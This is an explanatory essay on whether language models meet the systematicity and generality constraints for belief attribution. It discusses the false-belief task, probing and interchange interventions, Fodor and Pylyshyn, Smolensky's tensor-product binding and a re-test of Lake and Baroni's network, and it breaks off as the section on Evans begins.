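# Systematicity and the generality constraint: can language models attribute any belief to any agent?

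## What is asked of a system that attributes beliefs?

Attributing a belief means representing that an agent believes something, whether or not it is true. Psychologists treat this as part of theory of mind, the ability to track what others think, want and know. Large language models do something that at least looks like it. Given a story in which Anna has seen a blue cup and Ben has searched everywhere for his key, a model will probably answer correctly that Anna thinks the cup is blue and that Ben thinks the key is lost.

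In another version of the story, Ben is the one who saw the cup. Must a system that got the first two answers right also be able to represent Ben as thinking that the cup is blue? It seems so, since it can already represent Ben, the blue cup and someone's thinking something. If it couldn't, we would start to doubt that its two right answers came from attributing beliefs. Perhaps it never represented Ben as thinking anything, and had only learned that the name "Ben" goes with the phrase about the key. Philosophers have turned this reaction into two demands: systematicity, on which the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, and Gareth Evans's generality constraint, a condition on having thoughts with concepts as parts.

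The agent is whoever holds the belief, the content is what the agent believes, and a pairing is one agent combined with one content. Two agents and two contents make four pairings. A system that has seen Anna paired with the blue cup and Ben with the lost key has seen both agents and both contents, but the pairings of Ben with the blue cup and Anna with the lost key are still new to it.

The question concerns what the system could represent, not what it should conclude. In the original story Ben never saw the cup, so a system that gave him a belief about its colour would be wrong. Producing the sentence "Ben thinks the cup is blue" does not show that a system can represent the belief, since any program that copies text can do that. Copying is a real concern with language models. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked a model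 with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks that another thinks about the colour of a cup. When the text mentioned one colour, the model scored 0.94. When it mentioned two, so that the model could no longer succeed by repeating the only colour, the score fell to 0.28, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing between them.

If a system failed on the new pairing, we might deny that it attributes beliefs at all, or we might credit it with a weaker version of the ability. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) precisely models one weaker version. It treats a theory of mind as a small programming language, with a "thinks" construct for describing what an agent believes. Without one of its syntax rules, the language can no longer represent false beliefs, or beliefs that are true only by accident. The paper tentatively proposes that this reduced language is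 closer than the full one to a three-year-old's theory of mind.

Dropping the rule removes a whole class of attributions for every agent. It is hard to see which rule a system could drop so that it could no longer attribute the belief about the blue cup to Ben, but could still attribute the belief about the lost key to Ben and the belief about the blue cup to Anna. A special rule could forbid that one combination, but such a rule would be strange to find in a mind. If a system failed on only one pairing of agent and belief, that would suggest it had no general rule for attributing beliefs.

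### The false-belief task

The standard test of belief attribution comes from developmental psychology, where Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983. In one version, a boy named Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to a green cupboard. The problem is to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because he still thinks the chocolate is there. According to Leslie (1994), children can solve this kind of problem at about age four.

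The belief has to be false for the test to show much. If the chocolate had stayed put, a child could answer correctly just by thinking about where it is, without considering Maxi's mind. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces this reasoning to Daniel Dennett and others, who were discussing how to tell whether a chimpanzee understands minds.

Bloom and German also point out that the task demands other abilities. The child must follow two characters, work out that the absent one could not have seen the move, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where the character *will* look rather than where he *should*. So a child may fail for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. Passing is more informative than failing, but on their view even passing tests only one aspect of understanding other minds.

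The task's main limitation here is that it tests one pairing of agent and belief at a time. The agent is Maxi, and the belief is that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. A child who passes has not shown that she could attribute the same belief to Maxi's sister. Nobody doubts that she could, but there is more room for doubt with a language model.

Versions written for models mostly keep this form. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses 192 passages built from 12 templates. In each passage, two named agents move an item one after the other, and one of them, the target agent, either sees or misses the final move. The model then assigns probabilities to the target agent searching the item's starting location and its final one. Varying what the target agent saw pairs the same agent with each of the two locations, which is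 a step toward crossing agents with contents. But no passage tests what belief the model attributes to the other agent.

In Maxi's story, the child or model has to infer the belief from what Maxi saw. Steele and colleagues call this a derived belief, and contrast it with an asserted belief, which the text states outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". If a model gets a new pairing of agent and content wrong when the belief is derived, it might be unable to combine the two, or it might only have misjudged what the agent could see. Asserted beliefs rule out the second explanation, but they also make it easier for the model to copy the answer from the text.

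### Right answers and the reason they are right

Even if a model gives the right answer for every pairing of agent and belief that anyone tries, its answers don't establish whether one reusable internal structure explains why they are right.

A big enough lookup table could attribute beliefs correctly without representing agents and contents separately. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous memorised list. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the dismissive view of language models as the view that they approximate this machine. With $n$ agents and $m$ contents, a table needs $n \times m$ entries, while a system that represents agents and contents separately needs $n + m$ representations and some way of combining them. For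 20 agents and 50 contents, that is 1,000 entries compared with 70 representations. If every entry in the table is correct, no test on those 1,000 pairings will distinguish the two systems. The difference appears when a twenty-first agent is added, because the table has no entries for that agent.

Real models are unlikely to be purely one or the other. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model contains mechanisms ranging from memorised fragments of text to compact general procedures, and that the useful question is which of them the model uses for a given task. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) similarly ask whether models learn a systematic solution to tracking beliefs or rely on superficial statistical association.

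Conversely, a model might have the right structure and still answer wrongly. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount a well-known example in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In one false-belief story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it holds chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, passed the original stories but in many of Ullman's variations failed to recognize that the belief had changed. Although the model seemed to be reciting a familiar plot, Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors came from a poor grasp of what transparency implies, and that spelling out the implication removed many of them. If they are right, we can infer rather little from the errors about the model's ability to represent beliefs.

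Results like Ullman's have shaped the debate. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the earlier findings as showing that models are somewhat sensitive to what characters believe, but do worse than people and make mistakes when small details of a story change. It cites studies from 2023 and 2024, so the models they tested are now old. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests. Better scores help answer the first question, but researchers still dispute what the false-belief task measures in language models.

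Answering the second question requires looking inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural work, which treats the model as a black box and studies its outputs on a finite set of inputs, from mechanistic work, which examines the internal computations that produce those outputs. It adds that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. This matters for Ben and the blue cup because a model that fails on a pairing under one wording may succeed under another.

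### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token better.

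The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already at the position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

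$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed.

Attention works like a lookup. The model computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. The query describes the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key describes the kind of information the position offers, and the value is the information passed along if a query matches the key. The model multiplies the current position's query with the keys of the positions so far, and a function called softmax converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1.

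Suppose that in the phrase "the muddy bank", the query at "bank" scores 4 against the key at "muddy" and 0 against the key at "the". If we ignore other positions, the weight on "muddy" is $e^4/(e^4+e^0)$, or about 0.98. So the value from "muddy" makes up nearly all of what attention adds at "bank", which shifts the vector there toward riversides and away from finance. Each layer runs many such lookups in parallel. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the result as two axes of traffic: the residual stream runs up through the layers at a single position, and attention runs across positions.

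A language model can draw information from its weights or from the prompt, and the difference matters for attributing beliefs. The weights are parameters set in training. They stay the same from one prompt to the next and store general knowledge, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. The model computes its activations, including the vectors in the residual stream, afresh for each prompt. If a user types a story in which a made-up character, Anna, believes the cup is blue, training could not have supplied that fact. The model has to pair Anna with her belief using the prompt, and the weights can supply only a way of doing so, whether one general way or many narrow ones.

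The distinction is harder to draw with famous stories. Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4's training data probably included the published theory-of-mind tests, so the model might answer a question about Maxi correctly from memory, without working out what Maxi believes. This is one reason researchers write new stories with arbitrary names, objects and colours.

### Probes and interchange interventions

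A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether they can read particular information from them. The simplest kind computes $w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector $h$ plus a constant, and returns "yes" if the result is above zero. The researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024 with two models of about 7 billion parameters, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts. They gave the models false-belief stories and trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads, the units that carry out the individual lookups. The probes could decode what the protagonist believes separately from what is true in the story. For Maxi, they would decode the blue cupboard as his belief and the green one as the fact. The readings of the protagonist's belief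 were less stable, though, and shifted with changes to the prompt that should have made no difference.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a detective can learn where a man has been from the mud on his shoes, even though the mud doesn't affect how the man walks. Barez and colleagues therefore classify probing as correlational evidence unless an intervention supports it.

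An interchange intervention provides the causal evidence. As Prakash and colleagues define it, researchers run the model on an original and a counterfactual input, and replace certain activations in the original run with those from the counterfactual run. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, that is evidence that the replaced activations carry the hypothesized information. In a simple case from Steele and colleagues, the model processes "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers then copy one narrow slice of the model's internal state from a second item, in which the colour is red, into the first at the moment of answering, changing nothing else. The answer changes to "red", so the slice controls which colour the model attributes to Anna.

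Steele and colleagues found their slice with a search procedure that optimises for this kind of flip, and they acknowledge that such a search can find a slice that produces the flip under intervention but isn't part of the model's ordinary mechanism. They therefore compare each result with the effect of swapping a random slice, and they score the swaps on items not used in the search. Barez and colleagues add that an intervention can identify a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

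Scoring on fresh items is the precaution most relevant to Anna and Ben. If a slice found with one set of agents and contents still controls the answer for different agents and contents, the model probably uses a shared structure for all of them. If researchers had to search for a new slice for each pairing, the table would start to look like the better explanation.

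## What is Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and have neural networks met it?

A lookup table with every entry filled in correctly would attribute each belief to each agent, but something still seems to be missing. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known attempt to say what is missing in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They thought that neural networks were like the table in this respect. They challenged defenders of networks to explain why anyone who can think one thought can also think its recombinations, without turning the network into a symbol-processing machine.

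Researchers have since trained networks that recombine familiar parts quite well under favourable conditions. But no explanation has convinced both sides, and they disagree about whether better performance would help settle the dispute.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. Each unit adds up the activity it receives from other units, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a result. The weights are the network's only memory. Transformers are much larger and more elaborate networks of the same kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended what they called the classical view, that thinking is computation over symbols and that complex symbols have simpler symbols as parts, much as sentences have words. Both sides agreed that minds represent the world, but they disagreed about whether the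 representations have this kind of structure.

The argument starts with language. Imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. You could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, since you can learn any page of a phrase book without the others. Real speakers aren't like this. Nobody can say in English that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. (Vocabulary is different. Plenty of people know the word "cat" and have never heard of a deciduous conifer.)

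Thought seems to work the same way. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then anyone who understands both sentences about John and the girl can think both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals without language. If animal minds weren't systematic, we should often find animals that could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They granted that the question was empirical and said they would bet against finding such animals. They also allowed for exceptions, such as an animal that responds to the shape of a predator as an unanalysed whole.

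Symbols with parts would explain all of this. Suppose English allows sentences of the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, and a speaker knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and that "loves" is a suitable verb. She can then form four sentences, including "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl", and would need an extra rule to exclude any of them. The same goes for thoughts, if the thought that John loves the girl has representations of John, loving and the girl as its parts. Each part must also mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Words in idioms don't, so knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" normally mean doesn't help you work out that the man who kicked the bucket is dead.

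Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks provide no such explanation. A network might have one node that is active for the thought that John loves the girl, and another for the thought that the girl loves John. Researchers' labels for the nodes share words, but the nodes share no parts, so a network could easily have the first without the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same objection to a subtler proposal, in which the network has features such as "John as agent" and "the girl as patient". If "John as agent" is a single unanalysed feature, it is no more closely related to "John as patient" than to "has a handle".

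A language model could have this flaw. For example, it might have a feature for "the cup is blue, according to Anna" but no related feature for Ben.

The problem extends to inference. A network could infer that John went to the store from a premise that John and Mary went, and from a premise that lists four people, but not from one that lists three. Nothing in the design of a network rules this out, yet Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it obvious that no mind works this way. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a network might still describe how the brain *implements* a symbolic mind, as circuits implement a program.

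Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to explain why all the minds we find are systematic. They never denied that a network could behave systematically, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. If a network can implement a symbolic system, and symbolic systems behave systematically, then some networks do too.

One objection is that symbolic systems can also have gaps, if a special rule forbids certain combinations. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbolic systems are still systematic by default, because such a rule makes the system more complex and so would need a reason to be there.

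This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that minds have simple rules and not contrived ones, so symbols alone no longer explain systematicity. Some people on the symbolic side were dissatisfied with it too, and in 2014 Steven Phillips and William Wilson used category theory, a branch of mathematics, to try to identify the symbolic theories that *must* be systematic. If symbolic theorists may appeal to a default, a defender of networks might do the same, provided that training reliably leads networks to the solution without gaps.

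### Why a complete list explains nothing

Goodale and Mascarenhas sharpen the challenge with a tiny language. Suppose a community's language has exactly four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. We can read *R* as "loves", and *a* and *b* as names. The easiest way to build a speaker is to give it a list of the four sentences. Its behaviour would then be perfectly systematic, since the list contains every combination of the two names.

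But the list would still be a list without *bRa*, so being a list doesn't explain why it is complete. Four sentences can form 15 different non-empty lists, and if speakers merely have lists, we have no reason to expect one of these more than another. A grammar that puts a name on each side of *R* permits only three of the 15: all four sentences if the speaker has both names, *aRa* alone if she has only *a*, and *bRb* alone if she has only *b*. If a thousand speakers all had all four sentences, the grammar would explain why, whereas it would be a coincidence if they merely had lists.

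Goodale and Mascarenhas add that the speakers' brains might really contain lists, which may be the most efficient arrangement for so small a language. They argue that we would still need *some* level of description at which the sentences have parts, because otherwise we couldn't state the pattern, let alone explain it.

Likewise, a model that gets all four pairings of Anna and Ben with their beliefs right has only done what the list does. Adding a third name, like adding a new agent to the lookup table, would distinguish the grammar from the list, because the grammar would gain five new sentences at once and the list would gain none.

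### Smolensky's tensor products

One reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn was that they had misdescribed their opponents. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had often tried to put structured representations into networks, so the two sides couldn't be disagreeing about whether to use such representations.

Smolensky (1990) made the most developed of these attempts in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He wanted to know how a network can record which things go together. If a network represents Anna, Ben, the blue cup and the lost key by adding four patterns of activity, the total is the same whether Anna has a belief about the cup and Ben about the key, or the reverse. Many earlier networks avoided this problem by giving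 each slot its own group of units. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven such groups, one for each letter in the stretch of text it was reading. Smolensky thought this design lost much of the power that networks get from having many units share in representing each thing.

His alternative is to represent each *role* by one vector and each *filler* by another, multiply them to bind them together, and add up the results. In a sentence, the roles might be "the one who loves" and "the one who is loved", with John and the girl as fillers. For belief attribution, we can let the agents be the roles and the contents be the fillers. Take these vectors, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

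$$A = (1, 1), \quad B = (1, -1), \quad c = (2, 1), \quad k = (1, 3),$$

where $A$ stands for Anna, $B$ for Ben, $c$ for the cup's being blue and $k$ for the key's being lost. The tensor product $c \otimes A$ is a grid containing every number in $c$ multiplied by every number in $A$. Binding each belief to its agent and adding gives

$$c \otimes A + k \otimes B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

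The two beliefs now share the same four numbers, and no number belongs to Anna or Ben alone. To recover what Anna thinks, multiply the grid by $A$ and divide by $A \cdot A$, which is 2:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = c.$$

Doing the same with $B$ returns $(1, 3)$, the lost key. Ben's belief doesn't affect the result for Anna because the two agents' vectors are at right angles ($A \cdot B = 0$), so his part of the grid becomes zero when we multiply by $A$.

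Swapping the beliefs gives the sum $k \otimes A + c \otimes B$, a different grid with rows $(3, -1)$ and $(4, 2)$. Multiplying it by $A$ and halving gives $(1, 3)$, so Anna now thinks the key is lost. The new pairing uses the same four vectors and the same multiplication, so the network doesn't have to learn anything more. Each binding is systematically related to every other binding with the same agent or content, unlike the unanalysed "John as agent".

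The scheme has limits. Suppose a third agent, Cara, has the vector $(1, 0)$, and we bind some content $d$ to her and add it in. With only two dimensions, Cara's vector can't be at right angles to both of the others, so the procedure for reading out Anna's belief now returns $c + \tfrac{1}{2}d$, which is Anna's belief with half of Cara's mixed in. Smolensky shows that a network needs at least as many units as there are independent patterns to keep apart. He counts it as a virtue that performance declines gradually as the network fills up.

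The second limit affects relations. If a network uses the roles "lover" and "loved" and stores both that *a* loves *b* and that *b* loves *a*, the total contains both *a* and *b* in each role. Storing that *a* loves *a* and *b* loves *b* gives the same total. Smolensky notes the equivalent problem for two-letter strings. One way to avoid it is to bind each whole sentence to a further role before adding, which the scheme allows because it can be applied to its own products.

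Smolensky thought that the representations have useful symbolic descriptions, but that the network processes them by satisfying many soft constraints at once rather than by applying symbolic rules one after another. He therefore did not think he was merely implementing a symbolic mind. He thought a network that did only that would be just as brittle as the symbolic system it implemented.

### Does it have to work, or can it merely work?

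Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity: Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work*. According to Robert Hadley, a cognitive scientist who took part in the debate, their argument rests on a general principle about nomological necessity, meaning what the laws of nature require. Roughly, if it is a law that minds are systematic, then a theory has to show that minds built as it describes *must* be systematic, not just that they can be.

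The worked example shows why someone would say this. The crossed pairings required nothing extra because we designed the network to form bindings by multiplying any content by any agent. Someone else could build a network that could produce the bindings for Anna and the cup and for Ben and the key, but not the other two. So the example shows that networks can be systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had already granted.

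Hadley observes that if Fodor and McLaughlin are right, probably no existing connectionist system does better than Smolensky's. There is a good case that this shows the standard is too high, rather than that connectionism is in deep trouble. As we saw, symbolic systems pass the test only by default, and the decision to let any name fill any slot in a grammar looks a lot like the decision to let the network multiply any content by any agent. If the first decision counts as part of the symbolic architecture, it isn't clear why the second can't count as part of Smolensky's.

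Other papers take positions in between. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) objects that people had offered quite a few networks as answers to the challenge, but that it wasn't clear any of them met it. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* maintains that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the proposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, don't refute their conclusion.

*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory. Both options are bad for someone who wants a new theory of the human mind, but the second is fine if we only want to know whether a language model can attribute the belief about the blue cup to Ben. A network that implemented a symbolic system for agents and beliefs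 would attribute beliefs systematically, though Fodor could claim it as support for his view.

### How new is a new combination?

Hadley (1994) proposed that systematicity comes in degrees, rather than being something a mind either has or lacks, and based those degrees on what a system has encountered in training. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes them as follows.

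A system is *weakly systematic* if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, provided that each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. For example, a weakly systematic system trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" can process "Mary loves John", because "Mary" has already appeared as a subject and "John" as an object. A *quasi-systematic* system can also do this inside embedded clauses. A *strongly systematic* system can handle a word in a position where it never appeared in training. If "Mary" had appeared only as an object, the system could still understand a sentence with "Mary" as the subject. Hadley thought that people come closest to strong systematicity.

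The crossed pairing of Ben and the blue cup requires only weak systematicity on this scale if a system has already encountered Ben as someone who thinks something, and the cup's being blue as something that someone thinks, because both parts are then in familiar positions. Testing strong systematicity would require a system that had encountered Ben only as someone others saw or talked about, never as the subject of a verb. This is hard to arrange with a large language model, because an ordinary name like "Ben" will have appeared in every position somewhere in its training text.

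Researchers therefore tend to use small artificial languages in which they control every sentence. One of the best known is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. It has 13 words and 20,910 commands, and a network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so that "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walks. In the hardest version, the training data include one word only by itself, and the network must then use it in longer commands. Another version randomly chooses which commands to set aside for testing, and Vegner and colleagues suspect that it tests only weak systematicity. Even if 98% of the commands are set aside, the remaining 2% probably contain every simple command in every position.

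### Behaviour and representation

Vegner and colleagues think that much of the literature on SCAN and similar tests doesn't address the question Fodor and Pylyshyn asked. They distinguish *behavioural* systematicity, which means giving the right outputs for new combinations, from *representational* systematicity, which means having internal states with reusable parts. Most tests measure behaviour, although Fodor and Pylyshyn were talking about representations.

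The four-sentence list is an extreme case of the first without the second, but real cases occur too. Comparative psychologists used to test whether animals grasp the relation *same* by showing them a pair of identical shapes and asking them to choose another matching pair. Some animals were later found to solve such tasks by responding to how varied the display was, without using the relation. Similarly, researchers argued that a few simple modelling tricks were enough to perform well on SCAN without structured representations.

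The reverse is also possible, as we saw with the false-belief stories. One component of a large model might represent Ben as thinking that the cup is blue, and a later component might distort that representation before the model answers.

If a model behaves systematically on a test that really demands systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues think researchers need to check this inference by looking inside the model. They think finding the behaviour *without* the representations would be a breakthrough, because it would overcome the challenge outright. The result of such a check isn't obvious in advance, since the specialists they cite already disagree about what networks represent. Some argue that networks generalize poorly because they can't bind features together, while others argue that language models already encode symbols.

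### Lake and Baroni's network

In 2023 Lake and Baroni claimed in *Nature* to have met the challenge. They trained an ordinary transformer with a new method they called meta-learning for compositionality. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe the set-up in detail.

The network had to work out the meaning of a phrase in a language it had never seen, using a few examples. Each language had four content words, which stood for coloured discs, and three function words, which stood for operations on the discs around them. If the examples showed that "fep" means a red disc, "dax" means a blue one and "dax blicket" means three blue discs, then "fep blicket" presumably means three red discs. The network received the examples and the new phrase as one string and had to produce the sequence of discs.

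The network was trained on a great many such puzzles, each with its own language. The same word could mean a red disc in one puzzle and a function in the next, so the network couldn't memorise meanings and had to work them out from each puzzle's examples. Its weights stayed fixed during testing. The task resembles a story about Anna and Ben in that a language model also has to get the pairings from the prompt.

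For the main tests, Lake and Baroni used languages with three functions, which we can call "thrice", "surround" and "after". "Thrice" repeats the disc before it three times. "Surround" puts the disc on its left on both sides of the disc on its right. "After" swaps the order of whatever is on either side of it. In each language, one content word appeared only by itself in the examples. The network then had to interpret phrases that combined this word with the functions. Its success on these phrases was the evidence for the claim, and Lake and Baroni called their best version, the algebraic model, perfectly systematic. They also gave the task to people with no special training for it. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got 58% right.

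Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Lake and Baroni's study addresses the wrong question. It shows what their network does but doesn't explain why networks trained this way would have to behave systematically, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept every result and still ask for that explanation. This seems to describe the original challenge correctly. Still, it would be a considerable achievement for an ordinary transformer to learn to recombine parts as freely as a person does, and the rest of the critique concerns whether Lake and Baroni's network did.

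### The re-test

Goodale and Mascarenhas used the same trained network, the same three functions and the same kind of examples, and changed only the phrase the network had to interpret. They generated 100 phrases at random and tested each one under every assignment of words to colours. The assignment should make no difference, because a system that understands "thrice" can apply it to a red disc as well as to a yellow one. The network interpreted 51 of the phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

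They looked most closely at the phrase "$c_1$ surround $c_h$ after $c_h$ thrice", where $c_h$ is the held-out colour and $c_1$ is a colour that the examples do combine with function words. The part before "after" gives $c_1 c_h c_1$, the part following it gives $c_h c_h c_h$, and "after" swaps them, so the answer should be $c_h c_h c_h c_1 c_h c_1$. The network gave this answer in 1,993 of 4,320 cases, or 46%. Another 1,045 answers fit a different grouping of the words, in which "surround" applies to everything to its right. The examples never use "surround" this way, but accepting those answers raises the figure to 70%, and the remaining answers were wrong on any reading.

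This is striking because the same network, in the same languages, succeeded on Lake and Baroni's own phrase "$c_h$ surround $c_h$ after $c_h$ thrice", which differs by one word. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to a person who understands one sentence about who introduced whom and is stumped when the names change. The contrast may have a more mundane explanation. By the rules of the language, the answer to the easier phrase is six discs of the same colour, and swapping its two halves doesn't change it. Even the ungenerous grouping gives six. So a network could get that phrase right by producing the right number of discs, even if it was quite confused about the order. A second colour would expose the confusion. Similarly, Steele and colleagues' model did well on beliefs about a cup until the story mentioned two colours.

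Performance also depended on which colour was held out. The network was right 62% of the time when green was held out and 16% when yellow was. When Goodale and Mascarenhas emailed Lake, he suggested that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause and that they should try shuffling them. Shuffling raised the network's overall accuracy to 64% (2,785 of 4,320 cases) and its accuracy on yellow to 41%. But accuracy on red was 76%, so the colour still mattered. The improvement is also a problem for the claim of perfect systematicity, because the order of the examples wouldn't affect a system that had learned the rules.

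The third group of failures involves new rules. All the functions in training had produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with functions that repeat a disc some other number of times, and found that the network couldn't learn to repeat it nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving the disc alone. Within the training range, it did worse on longer sequences, which were also rarer in training. It failed outside that range even when the answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. A new network trained without any rules of length four couldn't reliably handle them, although its training included rules of lengths three and five.

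Human error doesn't really excuse these failures, even if a network only has to be as systematic as people are in practice. Nobody gave the new phrases to human participants, so there is no direct comparison. It is easy to believe that people would also make mistakes on the long phrases with several function words. It is much harder to believe that someone who could repeat a disc two to eight times would fail to repeat it once, or that people would struggle with yellow. Lake and Baroni also presented the algebraic model as a model of the underlying ability and had a separate model for human-like errors.

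Goodale and Mascarenhas go further and conclude that current networks without built-in symbolic constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their experiments are too narrow to support the claim about behaviour. They re-tested one small network trained only on these puzzles, with a vocabulary of a few invented words and colours. Their evidence about large language models is GPT-4's score of 58% in 2023, which is weak evidence about models trained since. They do show that a network can pass a test of systematicity that looks demanding and still fail very similar tests.

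### What the training data has to supply

If these networks are so sensitive to their training data, what data makes them systematic? Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) give a partial answer in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*. They modified SCAN so that every command has two clauses, each with one of eight verbs, as in "squat twice and crawl opposite left". One verb appeared only in the second clause during training but always appeared in the first during testing, so the network had to use a familiar verb in a new place.

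They then varied how evenly the eight verbs were spread across the second clause, and measured the spread by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log_2 p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the proportion of second clauses that contain the verb $v$. If the second clause always contains the same verb, $H$ is 0. If two verbs share it equally, $H$ is 1, and if all eight do, $H$ is 3.

Transformers and two older kinds of network all did better as entropy rose, and at the highest entropy they solved the task with no special machinery for recombining parts. At an entropy of 2, the transformer scored close to 100% when all eight verbs appeared in unequal proportions, and around 80% when only four appeared. At an entropy of 1, all three kinds of network did poorly. Varying the number of different training examples between 3,000 and 6,000 made little difference. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones,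 but all of them were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 5 million parameters, so we shouldn't infer anything about models a thousand times their size.

Presumably, variety forces the network to treat the verb as a replaceable part. The network can treat "and jump" as a single unit if the second clause always says "jump", but it does better to separate the verb from its surroundings if any of eight verbs might appear there. For comparison, Wold and colleagues included a network designed to treat verbs as interchangeable, and it solved the task at every level of entropy, including 0.

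More variety in the training data doesn't always help, however. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained Lake and Baroni's network so that rules of every length from two to eight were equally common, a more even spread than in the original, it struggled to generalize at all. The two experiments varied different things, and variety in which word fills a slot may help even though variety in the rules does not. Nobody can check this against the training data of a large language model because, as Wold and colleagues point out, real text is too messy to measure how its parts are distributed in this much detail.

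Fodor and Pylyshyn would see this as confirming their diagnosis, because the networks' systematicity depends on how their training happens to go rather than on built-in structure. But human systematicity might also depend on learning. Lake and Baroni suggest that young children face many tasks that call for recombining familiar parts, and may learn to be systematic by practising on them. If they are right, human systematicity isn't a necessary consequence of how the mind is built, and a theory that implies it is would be wrong. The question would then be how reliably an ordinary upbringing, or an ordinary training run, produces a mind with no gaps in its systematicity, which experiments like Wold and colleagues' can begin to answer.

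## What does Evans's generality constraint require of a thinker?

Fodor and Pylyshyn treated whether any minds have gaps in their systematicity as an empirical question, and expected that none do. Gareth Evans held a stricter view. If someone is said to think that Ben is hungry, but can't think of Ben as anything else or of anyone else as hungry, Evans would deny that her thought has one part about Ben and another about being hungry.

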